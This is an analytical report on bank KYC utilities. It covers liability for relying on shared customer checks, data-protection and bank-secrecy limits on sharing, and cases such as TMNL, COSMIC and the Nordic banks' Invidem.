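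A bank's federal regulator can, with the Treasury's agreement, exempt any bank or type of account from the identification rule by order. The regulator must consider whether the exemption is consistent with the purposes of anti-money-laundering law and with sound banking. Officials could perhaps use this power to test a safe harbor for an approved utility without new legislation, although an exemption from the whole rule would be broader than a safe harbor needs to be.

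### When relying is worth the risk

An example with invented numbers shows why liability weighs so heavily. Suppose that relying on someone else's check saves a bank $600 per customer. A criminal whom the check misses costs the bank $50 million in fines, legal fees and repairs to its controls. Relying pays only if the saving is greater than the extra expected loss. If *p* is the amount by which relying raises the chance of that loss, then:

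$600 > *p* × $50,000,000

*p* < 0.000012, or 1.2 in 100,000

The bank can therefore afford one extra missed criminal for about every 83,000 customers. If it has 20,000 customers, relying on the shared check saves it $12 million, and a single extra miss costs more than four times that.

Only the added risk counts, because the bank's own staff miss criminals too. If a utility's specialists miss fewer, *p* is negative and relying on them is worthwhile even without legal protection. This is a serious argument for utilities, but a bank will find it very hard to check. Suppose the bank repeats the work on 3,000 of the utility's files and finds no missed criminals. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it can then be 95% confident that the utility misses a criminal in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 files, but that is more than 80 times the limit of 1.2 in 100,000. To get down to the limit, the bank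 would have to repeat the work on 250,000 files without finding a miss. At $600 each, that would cost $150 million, and it would still reveal only the criminals whom the bank's own staff could spot.

A cautious compliance department can therefore be right to reject even a good utility. The department has no affordable way to show that the added risk is small enough, and the bank loses far more from one bad case than it gains from a good one.

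If a safe harbor covers 90% of the loss, the bank bears $5 million instead of $50 million, and the limit rises tenfold to 12 in 100,000. In general, a safe harbor that covers a share *c* of the loss multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − *c*). Covering 99% of the loss raises the limit a hundredfold, but covering half only doubles it, so a modest safe harbor might change few banks' minds.

A safe harbor changes who bears the loss when a check misses a criminal, but the criminal still gets an account. Suppose relying on a certain utility saves a bank $600 but adds 10 in 100,000 to the risk of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000, but if the safe harbor covers 90% of it, the bank bears only $500 and goes ahead. If the $50 million were a fair measure of the harm done, the bank would be saving $600 while causing $5,000 in expected harm, mostly to other people. Fines are a poor measure of harm,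 so the real gap could be smaller or larger, but the bank has no reason to take it into account.

The bank could instead ask the utility to agree by contract to repay its losses. The supervisor would still punish the bank, which would then have to recover the money from the utility. Since several members could rely on the same wrong file, they could all suffer losses at once. If twelve banks accepted the fraudster and each lost $50 million, the utility would owe them $600 million. Few vendors could pay that, so the agreement would be least reliable after a large shared loss.

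### Excusing reasonable reliance on a utility

CGAP has proposed changing the law to specify when regulated firms may rely on a KYC utility, and to relieve them of liability for errors in the utility's data if their reliance was reasonable. Reliance would be reasonable if, for example, the firm had no reason to doubt the data.

This would go further than the US rule, which covers reliance only on another regulated institution. But the test is close to the one American banks already use when a company names its own owners. If a bank may trust the exporter's word about who owns it, there seems little reason to give the bank less protection for trusting a utility that has checked that answer against a public register.

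The main objection is that a safe harbor weakens each bank's reason to check. At present, a bank that spots a mistake in a shared file protects itself from a penalty. Under CGAP's proposal, it would already have that protection as long as nothing had made it suspicious. It might even prefer not to look, because finding a reason for doubt would end that protection. And if no member checks, the utility loses the scrutiny of the customers most likely to notice its work getting worse.

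One shared check can be safer than twelve separate ones. Suppose every check has a 10% chance of missing a fraudster. If twelve banks check independently, the chance that at least one lets the fraudster in is about 72%. With one shared check, the chance falls to 10%, but a miss lets the fraudster into all twelve banks. The average number of banks that open an account is 1.2 either way, but the shared check is more likely to stop a criminal who needs only one account. In practice the difference would be smaller, because banks that look at the same forged certificate tend to make the same mistake.

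The objection is therefore strongest as a warning that the shared check will get worse once nobody has to worry about its quality. A well-designed safe harbor could partly prevent this by requiring members to re-check a small random sample of files and report what they find. If the bank with 20,000 customers re-checked 2% of them, or 400 files, at $600 each, it would spend an average of $12 per customer and keep $588 of the saving. If 1% of files contained an error that a second look would catch, the bank would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. A sample of this size would expose a careless utility, but not one that makes a catastrophic mistake once in 80,000 files.

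CGAP's outline also leaves open who would take on the liability it removes from the firms. If nobody does, the objection about incentives is hard to answer. If the utility does, a supervisor would need powers to inspect and penalise it, which would make it much like an obliged entity. Making the utility liable seems the better design, because the organisation that does the checking would also have the most to lose from doing it badly. The utility might still be too small to pay, so legislators might have to require it to hold capital or insurance.

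The EU has not followed CGAP's advice. Its 2024 regulation has no safe harbor for using a utility. CGAP suggested that a utility might monitor transactions for several firms and possibly file their reports of suspicious activity, but the regulation forbids a bank to outsource those reports to any utility outside its own group.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

In a February order, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for the US rules, stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opens another account at the same bank (FinCEN, 2026). A bank must still do so when a company opens its first account there, and again if it learns of facts that cast doubt on what it was told.

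On 17 November FinCEN proposed to make the February order permanent. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed the proposal as part of a wider effort to focus on the greatest threats and cut unnecessary burdens. According to *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask for more information about owners, including their immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors justify it. It would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify an owner. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

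None of these changes concerns reliance on another firm. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026) relays the Treasury's list, which describes the same three changes in more general terms. WilmerHale adds that the proposal covers only the requirements on beneficial owners. It therefore leaves unchanged the reliance provision in the identification rule, which gives American banks their protection.

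If the exporter opens a second account at its existing New York bank, FinCEN's change means the bank doesn't have to ask about the sisters and the trust again. A different bank would have to do its own check, unless it meets the conditions for reliance.

The other two changes could make shared files slightly less useful. A file that identifies an owner by an individual taxpayer number might need updating before another bank could use it. If only some banks ask about immigration status, their files will have less in common. WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a future administration may examine banks' reasons for collecting this information. Each bank would have to defend its own choice, so it has a reason not to leave the question to a shared body.

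The rule that FinCEN wants to amend contains a reliance provision, so utilities and their members could use the comment period to ask for a wider one. FinCEN probably could not add it to the final rule without a fresh proposal, since it would be a new subject.

A pilot that began in August addresses the problem of checks at different banks more directly. The Solo Network, a financial technology company, lets banks and fintechs share the results of customer checks and lists of known bad actors (Crosman, *Solo pilots bank-fintech data sharing while Treasury watches*, 2026). The pilot will test whether one institution can record its completed checks in a standard form that another can evaluate and reuse (PYMNTS, *Banks Target Repeat Checks That Drive Customers Away*, 2026). FinCEN is observing, and Solo is coordinating the work with the Treasury, the OCC and the FDIC.

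Solo has standardised less than Swift did. Institutions can keep checking customers in different ways, and only their records of those checks have to follow a common format. The receiving bank sees what evidence the first institution used, decides whether it is enough, and makes its own compliance decision without having to accept anyone else's judgment of risk. Twelve banks therefore don't have to agree on one rulebook, but someone at the receiving bank still has to evaluate each record, or at least each type of record.

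The legal weight of a record will depend on who sent it. If the sender is a federally regulated bank with the right contract and certificate, the receiving bank may be able to rely on the record and claim the protection that regulators described in 2003. Many fintechs have no federal financial regulator, and a bank could use their records only as a source of information. Crosman identifies another important use, which is helping a sponsor bank monitor the fintechs that offer accounts through it. A fintech that checks customers on its sponsor's behalf is closer to a contractor, and the sponsor remains responsible. Two records could therefore look identical on the network but give the receiving bank very different protection.

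A FinCEN observer does not give participating banks a safe harbor, and regulators may still penalize a mistake made while they were watching. The observer may still help, because the officials who would later judge whether a bank's reliance was reasonable can see what the records contain and object early. The most informative result would be how often the receiving banks repeat the check.

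## Establishing the right to share customer data

A bank needs the right to share its customer checks before another bank can reuse them. Customer files contain personal data, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a bank may do with it. Bank secrecy and the rules on suspicious customers restrict sharing further.

Suppose the exporter's French bank wants to share three items from its file with eleven other banks in a pool: a copy of the finance director's passport, a chart tracing ownership through Luxembourg to the two sisters and the family trust, and a note in which a compliance officer suspects the finance director of laundering money. The bank can probably find a lawful way to share the passport and the chart. The note is much harder to share, although it is the item another bank would most want to see.

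### The passport and the ownership chart

Under the GDPR, a bank needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The most relevant here are the person's consent, a legal obligation, a public-interest task laid down in law, and a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not outweigh.

The French bank collected the passport because it had to verify who signs for the company. If the exporter applies to a second bank, that bank has the same duty, so sharing the passport serves the original purpose. This matters because of purpose limitation, the rule that a firm may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. A utility that used the passports it held to compile marketing lists would break that rule.

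The GDPR also requires minimisation, which means using no more data than the purpose needs. If only two of the twelve banks deal with the exporter, the other ten have no reason to see its finance director's passport. A pool that every member can browse is therefore hard to defend, and it is much easier to justify one that shows a customer's file only to banks where that customer has applied. Swift's registry already has a similar control, in which each bank approves who can read its own record.

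The GDPR protects people but not companies, so the sisters' names and shareholdings on the chart are personal data, while the holding company's name and registration number are not. The sisters may never have dealt with the bank, so the utility's members have to decide who will tell the sisters that their details are in the pool.

The director and the sisters can generally ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected. If the ownership chart overstates one sister's stake, the bank that corrects it must normally tell everyone who received the old version. A utility could handle corrections better than separate banks, because one correction would reach everyone who uses the chart.

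Deletion is more awkward because members' rights to hold the same file can expire at different times. A bank normally keeps due-diligence records for five years after a customer leaves. If the exporter leaves the French bank but stays with the second one, the French bank's right to hold the file runs out while the second bank's continues. The utility therefore has to track a separate deadline for each member. Even a single bank can find it difficult to delete data on time. Danske Bank told Denmark's data-protection authority in 2020 that it had stored customer data across multiple systems for longer than necessary, as Finextra's *Danish data protection watchdog launches criminal case against Danske Bank* reported. In April 2022 the authority reported the bank to the police and proposed a fine of 10 million kroner, about €1.3 million, according to *Danish SA* (2022).

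### The note of a suspected offence

Article 10 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for data on criminal convictions and offences. A firm may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, has applied this rule to one bank's internal list and to a list that four banks wanted to share.

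Danske Bank's internal list held former customers whom the bank had reported to the financial police for suspected money laundering or terrorist financing and then dropped. In the bank's experience, such customers often applied again at another branch or in another country. The bank wanted its operations in Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland to check all new customers against the list.

IMY found in *Beslut om tillstånd att behandla personuppgifter om lagöverträdelser* (2022) that the list fell under Article 10, because a report to the police counts as data about an offence even if no prosecution follows. Danske Bank argued that it was legally obliged to make the check, since Swedish law requires it to assess each customer's risk. However, the law leaves banks much freedom in how they assess risk, and IMY considered the duty too vague to authorise processing data about crimes. The bank therefore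 needed a permit.

IMY granted the permit on the basis of legitimate interest. Swedish law bans firms from linking their registers of suspected laundering, but legislators had exempted banks in the same group, which showed that they accepted the need for such checks. The bank had also limited the detail in the list. Each entry gives the status "Offboarded", the customer's name, identity number, role, address, country of residence and citizenship, and the employee number of whoever handled the closure, but not the reason for it. A match leads to a closer look at the customer, not an automatic refusal. Only a limited number of staff make the checks, and the bank deletes each entry five years after the customer relationship ended. IMY can withdraw the permit if the bank departs from these terms.

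Four banks, SEB, Swedbank, Handelsbanken and Nordea, then proposed something closer to a utility. Each bank would "flag" risky individuals in a common system, and the others could "ping" it with a name and identity number. One version would reveal only whether the person had a flag, while the other would also give the reason, such as a police report for suspected fraud or a bank's decision to refuse the person as too risky. Neither the bank that set the flag nor the one that looked it up would learn the other's identity.

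IMY advised the banks over several months and published its conclusions in *Delning av kunduppgifter mellan banker i syfte att motverka ekonomisk brottslighet* (2025). It considered even a flag with no explanation to be offence data, because most of the grounds for a flag were reports to the police and a reader could probably connect the flag to such a report. In 2020 it had taken the same view of a list of people blocked from BankID, an electronic identity service, although that list showed only identity numbers and expiry dates. The French bank therefore could not solve its problem by replacing the compliance officer's note with a flag.

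IMY had nevertheless given banks a permit for the BankID list, so Article 10 alone does not necessarily prevent a shared list. The four banks also needed a legal basis for sharing, and IMY doubted that they had one. No Swedish law required them to share flags or expressly allowed it. The remaining option was legitimate interest, which Danske Bank had relied on successfully, but bank secrecy was an obstacle for the four banks.

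### Bank secrecy and the customer who must not know

Swedish bank secrecy covers all of a customer's dealings with a bank. It protects companies as well as people, so it applies to the parts of the exporter's chart that fall outside the GDPR. Former customers and unsuccessful applicants have the same protection.

The law forbids only unauthorised disclosure. A bank may share information with the customer's consent or when a law requires it, and legal writers say it may also warn other banks of a serious and urgent threat, such as systematic credit fraud. IMY thought a permanent system of flags probably did not fit that exception. Under the GDPR, an interest must be lawful to be legitimate, so if the flags breached bank secrecy, the banks would also lose their legal basis under data-protection law. IMY concluded that Sweden would probably have to change its law.

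Another obstacle is the ban on tipping off, which prohibits banks from telling customers or other banks about a suspicion. Sweden makes an exception for banks that have both the customer and the transaction in common. If the exporter moved money between its accounts at two Swedish banks, for instance, the banks could discuss that payment, but the exception would not cover a general warning about it as a customer.

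The ban on tipping off also weakens the right to see and correct data. The finance director can ask for the passport record, but a bank that disclosed the note of suspicion would be warning a suspect. The GDPR lets legislators restrict access in such cases, so an innocent director might never learn of a mistaken suspicion that several banks can read. Limits on who may read a note, and for how long, therefore matter more than they do for a passport record.

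Moving data abroad creates another difficulty. Sweden's exemption for banking groups covers only firms in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so a group could not use it to link its register with a New York subsidiary's. The GDPR also requires specific grounds for sending personal data outside the area, such as approved contract terms or a European Commission finding that the other country protects data adequately. A utility might be able to show the director's passport to a bank in Paris at once but need extra safeguards before showing it to one in Ghana.

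### Consent or permission in law

The exporter has reason to consent to sharing a passport, since it wants the account and would rather not send the same papers twice, but it cannot consent on behalf of the sisters. Under the GDPR, each person must be free to refuse and can withdraw consent later. Consent may therefore not be valid if a bank opens accounts only for customers who agree to pooling. A utility that depends on consent could also lose part of a file whenever one sister withdraws hers.

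A customer's consent can still help lift bank secrecy, even if the bank uses a different legal basis under the GDPR. The EU's reliance rules offer one such basis, because they require the first bank to hand over its identity and ownership information. IMY distinguished a similar Swedish rule from the four banks' plan because the banks wanted to share suspicions rather than completed checks.

Consent cannot work for the note because, as IMY observed, asking suspects for permission would practically defeat the banks' purpose. CGAP proposes different rules for customer details and suspicions. Banks with a customer in common could share changes to the customer's details if they informed the customer, who could correct the data or block the sharing. The law would also let banks and financial intelligence units confidentially share information about suspicions if they reasonably believed that sharing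 it would help against financial crime and that the recipient would keep it secure.

A statute can authorise sharing that the customer would refuse. In August 2026 South Korea introduced rules that let banks, telecoms companies and the police share data without users' consent to fight phone scams (Regulation Asia, 2026). But banks have to wait for legislators, who may permit less sharing than the banks wanted.

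### Who answers for a leak

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. If each of the twelve banks hires the utility to store its files on the bank's instructions, the banks are controllers and the utility is a processor. If the utility starts selling risk scores it calculates from the files, it becomes a controller for that use.

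Twelve banks that jointly choose the template, the retention periods and the rules on access are probably joint controllers. They must agree who handles customers' requests and who carries out the other duties, but the finance director can exercise the same rights against any of them, whatever they agree.

Joint control matters most after a breach. Suppose hackers steal the passport because the utility left a known weakness unrepaired and the banks never checked its security. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the finance director could claim full compensation from the French bank even if that bank was only partly to blame. The bank would escape liability only by proving it was in no way responsible. If it paid, it could then recover the other parties' shares from them. A large bank in a pool with small members therefore risks paying first and trying to collect afterwards. It is also liable to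 its anti-money-laundering supervisor for a wrong check.

A central store is also an attractive target, because one break-in could expose thousands of passports. Granting access file by file limits what a thief can reach with one member's password, but it does little against someone who breaks into the store itself, unless the utility also encrypts the files separately. Separate storage is risky too, since twelve banks with their own copies give hackers twelve targets.

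### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Five Dutch banks went beyond documents and pooled payment data. Launderers often spread money over several banks, so each bank sees only part of the pattern. In September 2019, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank gave themselves six months to study whether joint monitoring was technically feasible and what legal issues it might raise, according to ABN AMRO's *Dutch banks join forces to fight money-laundering* (2019). Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reported that the five banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year.

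Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. It was to start with corporate clients and look for unusual payments between the banks, according to *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020). For example, if an exporter sent small sums from one bank through accounts at three others, TMNL might see the whole route.

TMNL's legal basis was less secure than its technology. Its founders expected an amendment to Dutch law that would allow collective monitoring, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). Pinsent Masons explained that the government had proposed a bill to let banks monitor transactions jointly and outsource the work. TMNL also argued in a consultation response that some of its work was not outsourcing. It said a contractor could develop the analysis, generate alerts and run the computer systems without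 this counting as outsourcing, as long as the banks designed the monitoring process, approved the analysis and decided what to do about each alert.

In November 2023 TMNL was still opening its coalition to more banks (AML Intelligence, 2023). Three months later, the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* revealed that the banks' joint approach did not comply with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). In July 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because they considered its model incompatible with the regulation, though they planned to explore one that would comply (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

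As of 2026, the banks have given up the original model, but the provision in the new rules that a successor would need does not apply until July 2027. A Dutch statute might not have saved TMNL, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law.

### What the EU will allow from 2027

Article 75 of the regulation, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (European Union, 2024), creates a legal route for "partnerships for information sharing", through which obliged entities, and in some cases public authorities, share information to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. These partnerships can operate within one country or across borders.

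A partnership may share much more than Swift's registry holds. The information it may share includes customers' identities and owners, the purpose of the account, the source of funds, transactions, risk factors, and each bank's own risk analysis and suspicions. This covers all three items in the exporter's file, even the note. But the banks may share this information only where "strictly necessary" to carry out due diligence or report suspicions.

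TMNL may have failed that test because it searched a large volume of mostly innocent payments for a few suspicious ones. An ordinary KYC utility could also have trouble with it, since saving the second bank a day's work is not obviously necessary when that bank could ask the exporter for the passport itself. A utility that pools only documents may therefore be better off with outsourcing or reliance, and Article 75 will probably be most useful for information that a bank cannot get from its customer.

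Before a partnership starts work, its members must notify their supervisors, who check that it has the required safeguards and has assessed the risks to people's data. The supervisors consult data-protection authorities where relevant. The banks must keep a record of everything they share and be able to replace names with codes. They may not rely solely on what they receive and must assess it themselves before it affects a customer. If another bank refuses the exporter partly because of the French bank's note, it must record that the information came from the partnership. The members remain responsible for complying with the law.

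The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, had opposed an earlier draft and asked legislators to remove the sharing provisions. The EDPB (2023) argued that fighting crime is essentially a public task and that sharing on this scale would amount to mass surveillance by private firms. It feared that customers could be blacklisted and lose access to banking. Data on politically exposed persons could also reveal their political opinions, which the GDPR protects especially strictly.

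The board also complained that nobody had assessed whether the measures would work. EU governments had added them after the European Commission published its proposal, so the Commission's impact assessment did not cover them. The final text addresses some of the board's concerns by listing the information that may be shared and banning banks from relying solely on another bank's data. But safeguards are not evidence that sharing catches enough criminals to justify the intrusion, so the board's objection on that point still applies.

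The EDPB and AMLA are writing joint guidelines on how partnerships should work. The EDPB plans to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027. The rules apply from 10 July that year, so the guidelines may not be final by then, and banks may have little time to adjust their plans.

### Singapore's COSMIC

Singapore passed a law before its banks began sharing customer data. Confidentiality rules had prevented banks from alerting one another to customers' unusual activity (AMLP Forum, *Singapore launches COSMIC, an AML information sharing platform*). In May 2023 parliament authorised the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, to set up and own a platform for sharing this information (Central Banking, *MAS launches AML data-sharing platform*). The law is the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023, which Mathias (2024) names alongside subsidiary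 legislation in *MAS unveils COSMIC to tackle money laundering and terrorism financing*.

COSMIC opened on 1 April 2024 with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citibank and HSBC. It initially covered the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation. Banks can share information about a customer only if the customer's red flags meet set thresholds, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. If the exporter banked in Singapore and its invoices did not match its shipments, one bank might be able to warn another. If the exporter showed no red flags, the banks would share nothing, and each would collect the passport and ownership chart itself. COSMIC therefore addresses the information gap but does little to reduce duplicated work.

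Leon Perera, an opposition member of parliament, found the bill clearer about when a bank may disclose information than about when it must. In *On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill*, he warned that banks might flood the authorities with questions about what to submit. MAS planned to make some of the sharing mandatory later, according to A-Team Insight's *Monetary Authority of Singapore plans shared data platform to combat money laundering*. The Edge Singapore reported that a bank should not close an account solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on the platform's watchlist. The EU's Article 75 contains much the same safeguard.

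In August 2026 MAS announced that it would extend the platform to more major banks and more types of risk over the next two years, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). MAS says the platform has led to additional reports of suspicious transactions, the closure of a significant number of accounts and the discovery of suspicious networks, and the FATF recognised the platform's effectiveness in a recent evaluation (Fintech News Singapore). These results are encouraging, but without figures it is hard to tell how many of the closed accounts belonged to criminals. MAS says it must weigh wider sharing against the risk that banks will drop customers without good reason.

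The statute is an obvious reason why COSMIC is growing while TMNL's owners gave up its model. But COSMIC is also much narrower, because banks can share a customer's data only after that customer has raised red flags. A statute that let Singapore's banks pool every corporate payment might have met the same objections as the Dutch project.

### Legal obstacles and legal caution

Some of these obstacles have firmer legal support than others. IMY formally decided that a general duty to assess risk did not authorise Danske Bank's list. It gave the four Swedish banks only guidance, and described its conclusions as probable, partly because bank secrecy is a matter for Sweden's financial supervisor. The EDPB was commenting on a draft law. TMNL's owners acted on their own reading of a regulation that did not yet apply.

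The Swedish and Dutch cases also concerned suspicions and payments. The EDPB's letter did cover ordinary due-diligence data, but the EDPB objected to sharing on a very large scale without adequate safeguards. No authority in these cases stopped banks from pooling passports and ownership charts that a member bank could open only when the customer applied to that bank.

A bank that cites the GDPR as its reason for staying out of such a pool should therefore be able to name the test the pool fails. For example, every member might be able to browse every file, or nobody might have arranged to delete old ones. The utility can fix such faults. If the bank cannot name a failed test, its real concern may be that it would have to repeat the checks anyway, so even a small data-protection risk would not be worth taking.

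## Agreeing on one standard: the Nordic banks' Invidem

Banks that have the right to share a customer's file must still agree on what goes into it. Correspondent banks already asked one another similar questions, which the largest of them later wrote into the Wolfsberg questionnaire. Banks had no such form for checking ordinary companies. Six large Nordic banks set out to write one and founded a company, Invidem, to collect and check the answers. They agreed on a standard and opened the service, but in 2023 Invidem announced that it would close.

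### From plan to launch

Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea and SEB announced their plan in 2018. Regulators had criticised some of them for weak controls, according to PYMNTS's *Nordic Banks Collaborate To Improve AML, KYC*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Swedbank joined in August as the sixth and last founder.

The founders presented the venture mainly as a way to fix inconsistent paperwork. In Swedbank's *New step taken towards a common KYC infrastructure* (2018), the banks blamed a lack of standardised processes for slow, complicated checks, extra administration and higher risk. However, *Nordic banks collaborate to offer KYC services* (2019), by the American law firm Willkie, describes the venture as largely a response to the money-laundering problems that emerged at several of the banks from 2018.

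Both explanations are probably right, since the scandals made the paperwork worse. Nordic companies were getting more numerous and more complicated requests from their banks, according to a 2020 article by S&P Global Market Intelligence that BIIA, an association of business information companies, republished. The article cites a survey of corporate treasurers in which some companies needed as many as three full-time employees to supply KYC documents. But while customers want a standard with fewer questions, a bank recovering from a scandal has a reason to add some, to show its supervisor that it has become more careful.

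In July 2019, after the European Commission approved the joint company under EU merger rules, the six banks announced that they had set it up and that each would invest an equal share. According to Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019), it planned to launch in 2020 and to start with large and medium-sized companies based in the region.

The company, originally called Nordic KYC Utility, became Invidem in 2020, the year Marit Bø Bornstein took over as chief executive. By then the founders were running a pilot and had moved the launch to the first half of 2021. Invidem bought its technology from Encompass, which would gather data automatically, and iMeta, which would provide the core system for managing it, according to BIIA's *Invidem partners with Encompass and iMeta Technologies*.

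Invidem seems to have missed the second date as well. It had no revenue in 2021, and Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022) still described its opening as "recent" on 2 March 2022. Bornstein admitted at the launch that the road "has not been easy" (RegTech Analyst, *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics*). She told The Paypers that people sometimes discover very late how the parts of such a project depend on one another, and that working across borders complicates agreements. Invidem gained its first non-owner client in April 2022 (Constantinovici, 2022, *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*).

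### How Invidem handled a company's file

Suppose the machine-parts exporter is based in Gothenburg and has accounts at a Swedish bank and a Danish one. Invidem would first collect what it could from outside sources, such as company registration offices and stock exchanges. It would ask the exporter for the rest, verify the answers and put everything into the common format. Then it would sell the package to the exporter's banks, with a record of how it had checked each item.

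The exporter would supply its general information once and review it periodically. Bornstein told The Paypers that companies would gain better control over their data and could share one up-to-date file with several banks, insurers or other firms. Invidem would also monitor the file for changes, so the banks could learn of a new director before their next review.

Invidem used outside sources, so its checks were more independent than those in Swift's registry, where staff compare a bank's answers with the bank's own documents. If the exporter left a director off its form, Invidem could catch the omission by checking the company register. It would have had more trouble detecting someone who secretly controlled the family trust, because a register may repeat what the owners chose to declare.

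Invidem sold the banks facts about companies but made no risk assessments, which remained the banks' responsibility. "We are just presenting facts about a company," Bornstein said in the article that BIIA republished. Invidem limited itself in this way partly because of data-protection law and EU competition law. The six owners competed for the same corporate customers, so a shared company that showed one bank how its rivals rated or priced a customer could have weakened that competition. Invidem therefore collected only information that it considered commercially neutral. Bornstein also feared that a wrong assessment could leave a company without any bank account.

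### Why six banks ask different questions

Bornstein described two sources of disagreement. The four Nordic countries each interpret the regulations in their own way, and "each and every bank asks the KYC questions in their way". The national differences arise because the EU has until now mostly used directives, which each country writes into its own law. A Swedish bank and a Danish bank under the same directive could therefore have to follow different national texts, interpreted by different supervisors.

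A bank then adds questions of its own. Suppose the Luxembourg holding company owns all of the exporter, and each sister owns 40% of the holding company while the family trust owns 20%. The Swedish bank asks who owns 25% or more, and gets the names of the two sisters. The Danish bank considers the exporter riskier and asks who owns 10% or more, so it also needs to know who is behind the trust.

If the common standard sets the limit at 25%, the Danish bank has to ask the exporter for more names. If it sets the limit at 10%, the exporter has to give the Swedish bank more names than the bank wanted. The Swedish bank then pays for the extra names, may have to justify keeping them under data-protection law, and has to follow up anything suspicious it learns about them.

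Two questions can also look alike but require different facts. The Swedish bank might ask what share of last year's sales went outside Europe, while the Danish bank asks how much money the exporter expects to receive from each country next year. The exporter cannot work out one answer from the other. A common standard has to include either both questions or only one, and if it includes only one, at least one bank must change its form and any risk model that uses the answer.

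Including every bank's questions is the easiest way to reach agreement, but it can make the shared form much longer than any one bank's. Suppose each of the six banks asks a company 120 questions, of which 80 are common to all six and 40 are asked by no other bank. A form with every question would have 80 + 6 × 40 = 320 questions. Alternatively, the banks could share a core of 80 questions and each ask its own 40 separately.

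| Banks the company uses | Questions with no sharing | One form with every question | Shared core plus each bank's extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 320 | 120 |
| 2 | 240 | 320 | 160 |
| 3 | 360 | 320 | 200 |
| 6 | 720 | 320 | 320 |

A company with one or two banks would be better off without the complete form. The shared core never adds to a company's work, and it removes 80 × (*n* − 1) questions for a company with *n* banks. But the company still has to answer each bank's other 40 questions separately, and those may be the hardest. The core supplies two-thirds of the answers a bank needs, but it saves the bank much less than two-thirds of the work if most of the core is names and addresses.

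Invidem seems to have chosen something close to the shared core. It described its product as "generic" KYC information, and by 2020 its founders had agreed on a standard with more than 200 data points. Bornstein called this agreement a "unique advantage" over other utilities and expected it to attract more banks. It was an achievement for six competitors in four countries, but how much work it saved would still depend on what each bank did with its other questions. A compliance department can accept 200 common data points and still send its old questionnaire, particularly if the bank is under investigation and staff fear being blamed for dropping a question.

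### How the venture ended

Invidem lost 187 million Swedish kronor in 2021, before it had any revenue. In 2022 it brought in 29 million kronor and lost 181 million. A new company can reasonably lose money in its first year of business, but Invidem would have needed roughly seven times as much revenue to cover that year's costs of about 210 million kronor.

Invidem announced in 2023 that it would wind down. SEB, which owned a sixth of the company, wrote off 125 million kronor and attributed the closure to "reduced economies of scale". If the other five banks lost as much on their equal shares, the founders' combined loss was about 750 million kronor (€65 million).

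The explanation makes sense, because a platform like Invidem has to pay for its staff and software whether it sells a few files or many. But it does not identify what had reduced the scale. Fewer banks might have taken part than the founders had planned, or the banks might have bought fewer files. It also does not show whether the common standard contributed to the closure, and the owners have given no public account that settles the matter.

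The six banks agreed on a standard, so Invidem is weak evidence that banks cannot. It is better evidence that an agreed standard and committed owners are not enough. Invidem had the early investment from banks that McKinsey recommends. It also had the common list of information that McKinsey consultant Matthew Steinert expected such involvement to produce, according to the article that BIIA republished. According to Bornstein, customers asked almost every week when the service would open, but these were the companies filling in the forms, whereas Invidem's business was selling files to banks.

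The same article cited the Nordic banks' shared payment apps as a reason for optimism. Swish in Sweden, Vipps in Norway and MobilePay in Denmark had all come close to universal use, but each had succeeded within one country, under one set of national rules. P27, a Nordic payments company in which SEB also held a one-sixth stake, withdrew its application for a clearing licence in the year that Invidem announced its closure. P27 is a closer comparison for Invidem than the apps are because it also worked across borders, though two ventures are too few to show that this caused their problems.

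### What the EU's new standards would fix

The EU has since adopted rules that could do some of Invidem's work. Its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies directly, removes much of the difference between national laws. It also requires the EU authority AMLA to write detailed technical standards. AMLA completed its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) on 30 September 2026, but the European Commission still has to adopt them. According to Mondaq, the final version will apply from 10 July 2027.

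The draft specifies what information a bank must collect, which reliable and independent sources it may use to verify a customer's identity, and what features an electronic identity must have. If the exporter's Swedish and Danish banks must collect the same details about the two sisters and may check them against the same kinds of source, a utility can prepare one file that meets the legal minimum for both.

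Place of birth shows why this much detail is necessary. The regulation requires banks to record it, but a bank could still be unsure whether to record a town, a country or both, and what proof to accept. Swiss passports, for example, give the holder's place of origin instead of place of birth. If one of the sisters is Swiss, two careful banks could handle the same passport differently unless someone gives them a common answer.

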